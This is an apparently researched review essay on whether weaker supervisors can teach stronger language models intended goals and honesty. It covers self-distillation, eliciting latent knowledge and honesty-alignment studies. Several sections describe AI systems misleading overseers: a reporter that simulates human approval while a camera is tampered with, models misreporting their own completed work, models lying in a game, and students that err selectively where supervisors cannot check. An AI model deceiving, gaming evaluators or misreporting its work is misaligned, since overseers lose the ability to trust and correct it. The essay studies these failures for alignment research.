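Some students improve without receiving any extra information. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, sampled programs from a model and fine-tuned it on them without checking whether they worked. Six models improved on LiveCodeBench v6. When sampling, the researchers adjusted the temperature and excluded unlikely tokens. Excluding those tokens may have removed some random mistakes, much as a low temperature did for the chess models.

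A student whose teacher sees the solutions can also improve for reasons unrelated to those solutions. Qwen3 models can write out a long train of thought before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly. Many self-distillation experiments put the teacher in thinking mode while the student answers directly, which gives the teacher a second advantage besides seeing the solutions. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, separated the two advantages by training some students with teachers that saw only the problems.

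When the students answered competition problems directly, those whose teachers had seen no solutions did better than those whose teachers had. They led by 15.2 percentage points with the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 with the 8-billion-parameter model. With the smallest model they led by 1.4 points, which could be chance. The solutions were therefore unnecessary for the gain and seem to have reduced it.

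The teachers could use the solutions to solve problems themselves. On problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed 12 times, its accuracy was 1.1% without the solution and 64.2% with it. But when teachers with a solution judged partial answers that contained a mistake, they recognised only 13% to 25.5% as wrong. A teacher that can solve a problem may still be poor at telling a student where it went wrong, and this kind of training depends on judging the student's own steps.

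Qiu and Agarwal also applied a version of the sampling test. They selected problems that the models had failed in all 16 direct attempts, then trained on them repeatedly. Afterwards, the students solved these problems only 3.2% to 7.2% of the time when answering directly, but 61.7% to 78.2% of the time in thinking mode, so the ability they had in thinking mode had hardly carried over to direct answers. However, the problem sets were small and the training lasted only 6 to 30 updates, so longer training might have achieved more.

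Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found a similar pattern in students tested in thinking mode. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 percentage points from a teacher with no solution, 1.7 from one with the answer to a different problem and 3.1 from one with a polished solution. Given the number of comparisons, the extra 1.3 points from the solution could be chance. The gains were largest on problems that the original model failed in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode, which is what elicitation would produce.

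The solutions do sometimes contribute. In the same study, full reasoning traces added 2 points for another model, SmolLM3-3B, midway through training, although all its students later fell below their starting accuracy. Qiu and Agarwal provide cleaner evidence from a method called Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone. Their teacher and student were both in thinking mode and differed only in that the teacher saw the solution, so without it the student would have learned nothing. The students gained 0.7 to 1.9 points, whereas they lost 1.9 to 3.6 with ordinary self-distillation. The solutions must therefore have supplied the students' small gains.

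Feedback about what happened may be more useful than a finished solution. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* tested self-distillation on programming problems that the original model solved less than 3% of the time in 64 attempts. Using error messages and failed tests, self-distillation found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of extra text on tasks in which a model acts in an environment. Observations of the environment and advice that accounted for mistakes often helped, but a correct solution alone was not enough.

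Outside information can also enter through the choice of training examples. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) describes a model trained repeatedly on those of its own programs that passed a strict test of whether they ran. Each round improved the model further. The improvement was roughly proportional to the share of accepted programs that were correct, over a range from 25% to 100%. The model wrote all the programs, but the test supplied the information about which ones to imitate. Running a program can't show whether a supervisor would, on reflection, have preferred a blunt report to a reassuring one, so for values that information has to come from people or from what the student already represents about them.

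## The intended goal and the supervisor's judgement

A pretrained model has read a great deal about what people want, so a flawed supervisor might only need to indicate which goal it means. Burns and colleagues make a hopeful argument of this kind. A model that can write complicated code, they suggest, should also know whether the code follows the user's instructions, and the supervisor only has to elicit that knowledge. For a student to learn the intended goal this way, five premises have to hold:

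1. The student already represents the intended goal.
2. That goal fits the supervisor's labels better than its rivals do, or fits them equally well and is simpler.
3. The supervisor's errors are hard to learn.
4. What the student learns from cases the supervisor can judge also governs its behaviour in cases the supervisor can't judge.
5. The student comes to act on the goal and not merely to describe it.

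### What the student already represents

Pretrained models represent many of the concepts that people use to evaluate behaviour. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, for example, a linear classifier could extract a usable concept of harmlessness from a model that had only learned to predict text. But the concept also has to cover unfamiliar cases correctly. Burns and colleagues assume that the student has some concept, such as honesty, that extends to new cases in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the student does. They say this assumption may not be valid and needs testing.

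A student may have the right concept without knowing that it is the one the supervisor means. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a language model judged which of two poems was better. The researchers preferred whichever poem mentioned the sun, but they gave the model no labels, and it did no better than guessing. The model could surely recognise the word "sun", so a few labelled pairs would probably have been enough. A student therefore depends heavily on labels to learn an unusual goal, but may need only a hint to learn one that many people share and write about.

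Today's experiments may make elicitation look easier than it will be. Burns and colleagues concede that their students' pretraining text probably contained human answers to similar questions, so the students had already seen the level of performance the researchers wanted. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may not appear in any text, which could make it harder to elicit. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern, because its student had seen no labels in pretraining. However, object categories are visible in photographs, and goals may be harder to find in data.

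A 2025 essay, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, argues that if weak labels work by steering the student towards the closest match in its pretraining data, the student's judgement can't get much better than the best judgement in that data. For values, that could still be much better than the judgement of a hurried or careless supervisor. It might also be enough for Burns and colleagues' purpose, since they assume that people can align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values.

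### The human simulator

The main alternative to the intended goal is "say what the supervisor would approve". It fits the labels at least as well, because the supervisor's approval produced them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use an imaginary vault that protects a diamond to explain the problem.

An AI system operates the vault's machinery. Its predictor takes the video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video people like. Some plans may be too complicated for people to follow, and a plan can produce a good video by tampering with the camera.

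A predictor that correctly forecasts the video after tampering must contain information about the tampering. The researchers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on simple scenarios where they can tell what happened. The reporter could learn to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal information into an answer, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would say.

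| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a thief | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| A thief covers the camera with a picture of the diamond, then takes it | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only scenarios like the first two, both rules fit the labels perfectly. If the data also include a scenario like the third, the person labelling it answers "yes", and the human simulator fits the labels better.

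By Bayes' rule, very few of these errors might be enough to favour simulation over direct translation. Suppose the reporter starts out 1,000 times more inclined towards direct translation, and that under either rule 1% of labels are random slips. Labels on which the two rules agree leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. When a theft fools the labeller, the label "yes" has a probability of 0.01 under direct translation and 0.99 under simulation, so the odds shift towards simulation by a factor of 99. After one such label, direct translation is still ahead by about 10 to 1, but a second puts simulation ahead by about the same margin.

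EleutherAI interpret weak-to-strong generalisation similarly. They suggest that the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but that the student starts with a stronger inclination towards the truth. Neural networks don't apply Bayes' rule exactly, and nobody knows the starting odds for a goal. Still, the example shows why a high proportion of correct labels isn't enough. What the student learns depends on how many labels distinguish the two rules and which rule they favour.

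### Breaking the tie

One remedy is to find cases in which the rules disagree and the label is right, but this may not rule out every wrong rule. Christiano and colleagues consider having someone stage thefts to fool other people. The person who staged a theft knows what happened and can label it correctly, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get it wrong. But a reporter that simulates a very thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would fit all of these labels. It would fail only when an AI system used a trick that no person could understand, which is when people would most need its help.

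A small experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) produced a similar ambiguity. Language models played a game in which the prompt gave them a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained linear classifiers to read the bit from the models' internal activity, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true bit is always the same as the answer the game calls for, so a classifier could match the labels by learning either one.

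Jayabahu then tested the classifiers on conversations with rivals, where the two differ. The score was the chance that a classifier ranks a random case with a true bit of 1 above one with a true bit of 0, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier for one model scored 0.006, which means it ranked the cases almost exactly backwards. The classifiers for two other models scored 0.815 and 0.969, although those models had learned to give rivals the same answer every time. Classifiers trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for all three models. They also had about twice as many training examples, but the extra ones included cases where the two readings differ.

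Where no labels can separate the rules, training might favour direct translation because it is simpler. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person draws conclusions, while a direct translator needs only a mapping between the predictor's concepts and ours. But Christiano and colleagues point out that this mapping gets longer as the predictor's model of the world becomes larger and stranger, while the model of the person stays the same size. For a sufficiently advanced predictor, the human simulator could therefore be simpler.

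They find a similar difficulty with penalising slow computation, but consider that idea more promising because a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

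These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice. In 2021 Christiano thought it about 50% likely that there is a method that works even in the worst case.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use either no labels or labels from a much easier task. In one test, a model had to sort public statements by politicians and others into true and false, and the statements also differed in political leaning. Most methods sorted them by political leaning, which was more prominent to the model, even though the prompt asked about factual accuracy. In another test, the researchers added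 a character's remark to mathematics problems, agreeing with one of two solutions chosen at random. The remark made the methods worse at identifying the correct solution. Combining methods helped in some cases, but no approach worked reliably. A student may therefore settle on whatever distinction is most prominent to it, which could be whether someone approved of an answer.

### Whether the supervisor's errors stay hard to learn

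Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, which is the best evidence that a very capable student wouldn't copy ours. But they caution that their students hadn't trained on the outputs of small language models, and so may have lacked the features needed to imitate one. Future models will have trained on enormous amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. When the researchers made imitation trivial by putting the supervisor's answer in the question, the students' advantage over their supervisors nearly disappeared.

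The 2025 essay argues that a student only somewhat stronger than its supervisor may be unable to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, but that a far stronger one should manage it with enough labels. It compares weak-to-strong learning to emulating an old games console, which takes a much more powerful computer than the console. If the essay is right, the effect would weaken as the gap between people and AI systems grew.

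Some human errors should remain hard to learn however capable the student is. If a reviewer approves a bad report because of a misread line or a passing mood, nothing in the report predicts the mistake. Errors that follow from how people think are the dangerous ones, because a student with a good model of people can predict them.

The essay's remedy is to limit how much the student can learn from the labels in total. Each label shifts the odds between hypotheses by a limited factor, and the factor shrinks as the labels accumulate. This protects the student's starting inclinations, whether good or bad. In the vault example, if all the labels together could shift the odds by at most a factor of 100, a reporter that started 1,000 to 1 in favour of direct translation would end no worse than 10 to 1 in favour, but the labels could never correct a reporter that started 1,000 to 1 against it. The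 essay acknowledges that the method offers no extra hope for superhuman performance or for unfamiliar situations.

### From judged cases to unjudged ones

People would train the vault's reporter while a weak AI system operated the machinery, because they could follow what that system was doing. They would then rely on the reporter when a stronger system was in charge. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that the reporter would keep answering honestly, because translating the predictor's understanding may be the most natural way to answer any question. But nothing in the training data requires the reporter to stay honest under the stronger system.

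Preferences learned from one dataset don't always carry over to similar ones. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students on weak labels from one preference dataset and tested them on others in the same broad category, such as harmlessness. The datasets differed in their prompts, response styles and rating methods. One student outperformed its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on new examples from its own dataset but by only 0.52 points on another dataset. A student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own dataset, which is possible only when the ceiling is almost level with the supervisor. On a different dataset, its measured transfer was −0.39 points.

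Le and colleagues suggest that weak labels pull the student's internal features towards the peculiarities of one dataset. To counter this, they penalised the student when its internal activity moved far from that of the original pretrained model. This method was best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained this way still finished 2.61 points below its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset.

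People could judge the examples in all of these datasets, so the researchers could score the students. Moving to cases that nobody can judge is probably a bigger change, and nobody could measure the loss in the same way.

### Knowing a goal and acting on it

A model can contain the right answer and still not act on it. In Jayabahu's experiment, the model whose classifier scored 0.006 lied to rivals every time, yet the classifier trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit perfectly from the model's internal activity. Jayabahu notes that this shows the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

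Burns and colleagues have a plan that partly avoids the problem. They would elicit a model's knowledge of whether some behaviour is safe or honest, then use that model as a reward model for training other systems, or simply ask it questions. The model would then only have to judge well. They assume that pretrained models are intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so have no reason to mislead anyone. The plan could also fail because a system trained to get high scores may find and exploit the cases that the judge gets wrong. They did not test this and list it as future work.

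*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* raises a broader objection. It argues that AI systems capable of large scientific projects will need to pursue goals robustly, and that training on behaviour can't precisely specify what such a system ultimately aims at. A system that wants to protect the diamond and one that wants people to believe the diamond is safe could behave identically throughout training.

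A system may not need to have exactly the goal people intended. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, its motivations only have to result in safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters. This lower standard seems easiest to meet for narrow requirements, such as never disabling a camera. According to the essay, the motivations would still have to work the first time safety depended on them.

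### What each mechanism would need

Dark knowledge could improve a goal if the supervisor's degrees of preference were more accurate than its verdicts. Preference training can already use them. A reward model gives each response a score r, and the probability that it prefers response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a supervisor scores a falsely reassuring software report at 1.2 and a blunt, accurate one at 1.0. A hard label records only that the false report scored higher. A soft label gives the false report a probability of 0.55, so the student learns that the two scores were nearly equal. The soft label weakens the supervisor's error but doesn't reverse it. To prefer the accurate report, the student would also need other labels that favour accuracy more strongly, and a reason to treat this case like those.

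Regularisation would correct the supervisor's errors only if the intended goal were simpler for the student to learn than those errors. A general liking for reassurance is probably simpler than a goal with many exceptions. This matters more with repeated self-distillation. EleutherAI suggest that after relabelling its own data many times, a student might converge on whatever rule is most salient to it, even if that rule is unrelated to the original task.

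Averaging over supervisors would correct their errors only if those errors differed and the supervisors shared a goal. Chess players blunder in different ways, but they are all trying to win. Suppose instead that two reviewers want short reports because they are busy, and a third wants every caveat. All three may be judging correctly by their own standards. A majority vote might settle the matter fairly by giving two of them what they want, but it wouldn't correct an error.

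Error filtering requires someone who knows which value judgements are wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained their filter on questions with known answers. The nearest equivalent for values is a case where someone knows more than the supervisor did. For example, an engineer could plant a flaw in a program and then ask reviewers to rate reports on it. A filter trained on planted flaws learns about errors that someone already understands, but it may miss errors that nobody has thought of. Error filtering still seems the most promising of the four mechanisms for values, because only it uses evidence from outside the supervisor's judgement.

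### What better values would mean

A supervisor's value judgement can be wrong only relative to some standard. One possible standard is the supervisor's own considered view, meaning what they would want after learning more and thinking longer. By this standard, a student has better values than its training labels if it acts as that view would favour. For example, a reviewer who approved a reassuring report on a program would probably withdraw the approval after learning that the program had a serious flaw. Researchers can therefore test some claims about better values by revealing the flaw and asking the reviewer again.

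Christiano and colleagues sketch how an AI system could use this standard even for questions that nobody can answer yet. A person chooses which possible near-future version of themselves, or which other person, they would most trust to decide. Whoever they choose then makes the same kind of choice, and so on. The AI system tries to act as the last one chosen would want. Nobody has to evaluate the distant future directly, because each person only judges whether the next one is in good condition to decide.

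Such a chain could go wrong without anyone noticing. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, someone who wants the world to contain more paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement so skilfully that a viewer decides, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer's considered view now favours paperclips. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many possible futures that the person would have regarded as equally good beforehand. In almost all of them, the person saw some other advertisement and doesn't care about paperclips. But the majority of futures can also mislead. In another of their examples, most possible mixtures of air would slowly damage people's reasoning, so the unusual future with normal air would be the one to trust.

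Considered views may also be wrong. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, a cruel supervisor could reflect carefully, remain cruel and be mistaken. This view makes outperforming a supervisor on values most like outperforming one at chess, because there is a right answer to find. It also explains why people describe some changes in moral opinion as progress. However, there is no agreed set of answers to score a student against. A student that had discovered a moral truth and one that had gone badly wrong could look the same to a supervisor who rejected both conclusions. A student that followed the moral truth against its supervisor's considered wishes would have better values but would not have learned the intended goal.

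Existing benchmarks can't show whether a student has learned the intended goal or only the supervisor's judgement of it. The language tasks of Burns and colleagues include moral judgements, such as whether an excuse is valid, but agreement with the labels shows only that a student has matched the judgements behind them. When EleutherAI repeated the experiments, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of 1 on three of the ethics datasets, which left almost no room for the student to improve on the supervisor.

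On a third view, a student that departs from its supervisor's values has different values, not better or worse ones. This seems right for matters of taste. A model that preferred poems about the sea would not be correcting the researchers who liked poems about the sun. Canavan and colleagues treat some political questions similarly. They mixed statements of political values with mathematical solutions and wanted the methods to give the political statements intermediate scores, reasoning that such statements have no definite answer. If all values were like this, a student could still outperform its supervisor at working out how to achieve a goal, but not at choosing one.

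The three views lead to the same conclusion in many practical cases. If a reviewer wants working software and approves a report only because it hides a flaw, the approval is a mistake under all three. They differ on a reviewer who knows about the flaw, has thought it over and still prefers to hear that all is well. Christiano and colleagues hope that AI systems can leave such questions to people, provided the systems keep people safe and give them time to think. The systems would need to answer plain questions honestly, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, but would not need to know what is good.

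## Honesty under weaker supervision

If AI systems answered plain questions honestly, people could decide the harder questions of value themselves. Several research groups have studied whether a student can learn honesty, or something close to it, from a supervisor that knows less than it does, though they don't all define honesty the same way.

In the ordinary sense, a model that reviews software is honest if it reports what it believes, such as saying a program has a flaw when it thinks there is one. Some researchers instead call a model honest if it admits ignorance, for example by saying that it can't tell whether the login code is safe. Others ask whether the model misleads a supervisor who can't check its work. A model that does might review the simple parts of a program properly but not report flaws in the parts its supervisor doesn't understand.

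A model can be honest in one of these senses but not in another. If it answers "I don't know" to everything, it never overclaims, but it hides what it believes. If it lists only the minor flaws, it may believe every word of its report and still give the supervisor a false impression.

### Truth and belief

Truthfulness is easier to score than honesty because it depends only on the facts. In each of these four cases, the model reports that a program is sound.

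| The program is | The model believes it is | Is the report true? | Is the report honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Yes | Yes |
| Flawed | Sound | No | Yes |
| Sound | Flawed | Yes | No |
| Flawed | Flawed | No | No |

Someone who knows whether the program has a flaw can fill in the third column but not the fourth. Training that rewards true reports would reward the model that said the opposite of what it thought and happened to be right, and would penalise the model that made an honest mistake.

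To score honesty, researchers need evidence of what the model believes. They can ask a question many times and check whether the answers agree, or look for the belief in the model's internal activity. Neither method is conclusive, because a model can repeat a lie, and in Jayabahu's game one classifier had learned to read the answer the game required instead of the true bit.

A model's written reasoning is another possible source of evidence, but it often doesn't show whether the model intended to deceive. The study *why do models task game* looked at models that misreport their own work, mainly DeepSeek v4 Pro. The reasoning before a false report often contained no plan to deceive. A typical line was "Let me summarize what I've done." The model might have intended to deceive, or it might have followed a habit of writing summaries that sound successful.

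The study gives weak evidence for the second explanation. Models that cheated more often on longer tasks were also more likely to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. That could reflect a general tendency to make things up, but both behaviors might have another cause, such as the developer's priorities.

### Admitting ignorance

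Even an honest supervisor can teach a student to misreport what it knows. Suppose a supervisor knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and the student knows those 60 and 30 more. The supervisor honestly labels the 40 questions it can't answer "I don't know". A student that copies these labels will deny knowing 30 answers it knows.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Honesty Alignment via Learning-to-Rank Supervision*, avoided this problem by using a supervisor that reads the student's own internal activity. Their supervisor, which they call an honest head, is a network of only three layers attached to one of the inner layers of a language model. They trained it as follows:

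1. They fine-tuned the language model on 2,000 questions with known answers.
2. The model wrote several candidate answers to each question, and the researchers graded them. A correct answer got 3 points and a wrong one got 0. An admission of uncertainty got 2 points if the model didn't know the answer and 1 point if it did.
3. The honest head learned to rank the candidates in the order of their grades.
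4. The head then helped to choose the best candidate for each of the remaining questions, whose correct answers the researchers had removed.
5. The language model trained on the chosen answers.

To decide whether a model knew an answer, Xie and colleagues sampled its responses and checked whether more than 10% of them were correct. Their honesty score combines how often the model admits ignorance on questions it doesn't know with how often it does so on questions it knows:

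honesty score = (admissions on unknown questions + 100 − admissions on known questions) / 2

Both rates are percentages. A model scores 50 if it always admits ignorance or never does. The student that copied its supervisor's 40 admissions would score 83, because it would admit ignorance on all 10 questions it didn't know and on a third of those it knew.

The table gives results for PopQA, a collection of factual questions about people, places and other things with entries in a public database.

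| Model | Training | Admissions, unknown questions | Admissions, known questions | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None, cautious prompt | 3.7 | 8.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,000 labelled questions | 47.6 | 13.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Labelled questions and the head's choices | 60.2 | 15.3 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None, cautious prompt | 24.9 | 9.9 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2,000 labelled questions | 65.3 | 19.9 | 72.7 |
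| Gemma 2 9B | Labelled questions and the head's choices | 69.3 | 11.0 | 79.2 |
| Mistral 7B | None, cautious prompt | 4.2 | 4.4 | 49.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 2,000 labelled questions | 56.3 | 11.7 | 72.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Labelled questions and the head's choices | 69.2 | 12.6 | 78.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the 2,000 labelled questions. The head's choices added another 5 to 6.5 points here and 3.4 to 6.1 points on two other sets of factual questions.

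Only part of that gain came from the student outperforming its supervisor. When the head picked among Llama's candidate answers, without further training, the score on PopQA was already 70.8. Training on the chosen answers raised it to 72.5. On the other two datasets, this training added 1.0 and 1.2 points.

The head also had its own bias, which substantially raised the rate of admissions on known questions when the head chose answers without input from the language model. Xie and colleagues reduced this effect by also counting the probability the language model assigned to each answer. This gives the student's own predictions some weight against the supervisor's, as the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues does.

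This experiment comes closer to measuring honesty than most, because it scores each model against what that model knows. But it defines knowledge by accuracy. If a model firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so, it loses points for not admitting ignorance, even though it said what it believes. If a model gets a question right in one attempt out of eight, it counts as knowing the answer, so it also loses points for a reasonable "I'm not sure." Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their test of knowledge is sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

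### Truthful answers with few labels or none

A model that only answers "I know" or "I don't know" doesn't express how confident it is. *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty as recognising the limits of one's knowledge and expressing calibrated confidence. For example, a calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence.

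In the first stage of their method, the model learns to state a confidence that matches its self-consistency, which is how often its own answers to a question agree. This stage needs no labels for correctness. The second stage uses a small number of labels showing whether answers were right to adjust the stated confidence.

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" in nine of ten attempts to name Australia's capital. After the first stage, it might give 90% as its confidence. If the labels then show that answers this consistent are right only 70% of the time, the second stage would lower its stated confidence to about 70%. The answer would still be wrong, but the model's confidence would be a better guide to its accuracy across many questions.

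The first stage is closer to honesty in the ordinary sense, because the model learns to report how confident it is in an answer. The second stage makes those reports more accurate. With 1,000 correctness labels, Ni and colleagues came close to the best result from full supervision, which would have taken about 550,000. Their method also did better than calibration alone on MMLU, a set of exam questions not covered in training.

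That result is encouraging for supervisors who can check very little, but they still have to check some answers. Self-consistency can't distinguish a widespread misconception from a fact, because a model may repeat either every time. Supervisors therefore need a way to find out how often consistent answers are wrong, and for questions that nobody can answer, the labels would have to come from easier questions.

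This difficulty is greater for methods that try to find the truth without reliable labels. They must look for a pattern that true answers share, but false answers may share it too. For example, most of the methods Canavan and colleagues tested sorted statements by political leaning instead of truth.

The two results are compatible. A model's confidence in its own answers seems fairly easy to elicit, since repeated sampling already shows much of it. It is harder to get a model to sort statements by truth when another distinction between them is more prominent.

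### Fairness, robustness and privacy

In *Generalizing Trust*, Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether students can improve on their supervisors in fairness, robustness and privacy. Like honesty, these are properties people want from a model in addition to accuracy. In experiments described in the 2025 version of the study (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues), a language model with 14 million parameters supervised one with 410 million.

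To test fairness, the researchers had the models predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and measured the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much. To test robustness, they had the models judge whether text was positive or negative after it had been rewritten in another style, such as Shakespearean English. In a second robustness test, the models answered questions whose wording had been altered to fool them. To test privacy, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of real emails from the training data and measured how much of the rest the models reproduced.

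The researchers trained the supervisor and student with no added loss term, with one for the supervisor only, and with one for both. The term encouraged the property in question. For fairness, it penalised predictions that varied with a person's sex. "Yes" in the table means that the student did better than its supervisor and the strong ceiling did better than the student.

| Extra term applied to | Fairness | Robustness to style | Robustness to altered wording | Privacy |
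|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The robustness gains are gains in accuracy on difficult inputs, so they resemble the usual results of weak supervision. For example, when only the supervisor had the extra term, it classified 72% of the restyled texts correctly and its student classified 75%. The gain on altered wording was less dependable, and it disappeared with a 70-million-parameter supervisor even when both models had the extra term.

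Fairness is more informative about values, because a model can predict incomes accurately and still treat men and women differently. Students of fairer supervisors became fairer, but they surpassed their supervisors only when their own loss also penalised unfairness. An equivalent loss term for honesty would have to penalise a student for saying what it doesn't believe, so computing it would require access to the student's beliefs.

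The results were worst for privacy. Without any privacy training, the supervisor reproduced 18% of the emails' continuations and the student 45%. Training the supervisor for privacy lowered its rate to 14%, but the student's only to 44%. When the student was trained for privacy as well, it still reproduced 26%. Larger models memorise more of their training data, and even the strong ceiling was no more private than the small supervisor.

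Honesty may resemble privacy in that a supervisor's labels contain little information about what either depends on. A model's honesty depends on what it believes, just as whether it leaks emails depends on what it has memorised.

### Mistakes where the supervisor can't check

Honesty matters most when a supervisor can't tell whether the student is right. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether students given conflicting aims behave worse in just those cases.

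The students learned to judge which of two responses was more harmless, using 4,000 pairs labelled by a smaller model. Some students also had a conflicting training objective. In one version, the loss rewarded a student for preferring the harmful response whenever it already favoured that response. In a more realistic version, the student also trained on 4,000 pairs showing which responses people found more helpful. The models ranged from GPT-2 to OPT-6.7B, and later experiments added Mistral-7B and Llama 3 models.

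A conflicting aim makes a student worse at judging harmlessness. Yang and colleagues looked at the test pairs that a student got right without the conflict and wrong with it. They then calculated what they call the deception score:

deception score = (lost answers that the student's model knows and the supervisor doesn't) / (all lost answers)

A model counts as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gives that answer a probability of at least 0.75. In the first experiments, all scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor. Scores rose with stronger students and weaker supervisors.

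Random errors would produce a score above zero, though Yang and colleagues say any such score shows deception. Suppose that in 30% of the pairs the student originally got right, the student's model knows the answer and the supervisor doesn't. If the conflict made the student lose 100 of its correct answers at random, about 30 would come from that 30%, giving a score of 0.3.

They partly address this by comparing the score with the size of the category. With GPT-2-XL as supervisor, the score grew faster than the category as students became stronger, particularly when the loss directly rewarded harmful choices. They conclude that stronger students are more prone to deceive.

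A less sinister explanation is that the student has learned least from its supervisor about the pairs the supervisor doesn't understand, so its correct answers there may be the easiest to overturn. Suppose that, without the conflict, the student gives the right response a probability of 0.90 when the supervisor knows the answer and 0.55 when it doesn't. If the conflicting aim lowers every logit difference by 0.5, these probabilities fall to 0.85 and 0.43. Only the second drops below 0.5, so only that answer changes. The shift in logits is the same everywhere, so the student doesn't need to know what its supervisor can check.

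The explicit version of the conflict may strengthen this effect, because it adds reward only where the student already leans towards the harmful response. Scores were also high in two further experiments, one in which students saw which response the supervisor preferred but not its confidence, and one in which they trained only on pairs the supervisor had labelled confidently and correctly. Neither result rules out the explanation. Students in the second experiment had no labels for the pairs their supervisor didn't understand, so their answers there could be even easier to overturn.

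Mistral-7B became more accurate when it learned from an intermediate model, which the weak supervisor had trained, instead of directly from the supervisor. Its deception score also fell but stayed far from zero. Yang and colleagues suggest that the intermediate model could answer some questions that the weak supervisor couldn't, which left fewer questions on which Mistral could deceive its supervisor. However, better labels would also raise the accuracy and lower the deception score of a student that wasn't deceiving anyone.

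The experiment therefore measures where accuracy is lost, and the implications for honesty depend on why it is lost. Researchers could test for selective misbehaviour more directly by telling a student whether its supervisor will be able to check an answer, then seeing whether its behaviour changes on the same questions.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, studied a related failure, in which a student is confidently wrong about something its supervisor is unsure of. They call this blind-spot deception and measure it as the share of the student's errors in which the student scores the right response below 0.25 and the supervisor scores it between 0.25 and 0.75.

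They used Llama models and two datasets of human preferences between responses, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. The supervisor learned from human labels, either by fine-tuning on the preferred responses or by reinforcement learning (RLHF). The student learned from the supervisor's labels by one of the same two methods. Reinforcement learning from an AI model's preferences is called RLAIF.

| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
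|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Fine-tuning | RLAIF | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| RLHF | Fine-tuning | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| RLHF | RLAIF | 0.457 | 0.073 |

In every pairing, the share was higher when the student learned by reinforcement. The effect of the supervisor's training depended on the dataset. Among students trained with RLAIF, those with an RLHF supervisor had a higher share on PKU-SafeRLHF and a lower share on HH-RLHF.

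The variance of the student's confidence scores was the best warning sign. Its rank correlation with the share of confident blind-spot errors was 0.93, and 0.89 without the most extreme case. Osooli and colleagues call these correlations exploratory because they come from only eight combinations of dataset and training method.

Part of the correlation may also follow from the definitions. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the standard deviation of the fine-tuned students' scores was only about 0.12. If those scores centred on 0.5, few could have fallen below 0.25, however often the students were wrong. For the student with the highest share, the standard deviation was about 0.30.

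These errors could come from the supervisor's labels, though they are not simply inherited, since the supervisor's probabilities were close to even. The students learned only which response the supervisor preferred, so a supervisor that gave the right response a probability of 0.45 and one that gave it 0.05 would have supplied the same label. A student trained on such labels may become highly confident where its supervisor was not, because the labels omit the probabilities that soft labels would have included.

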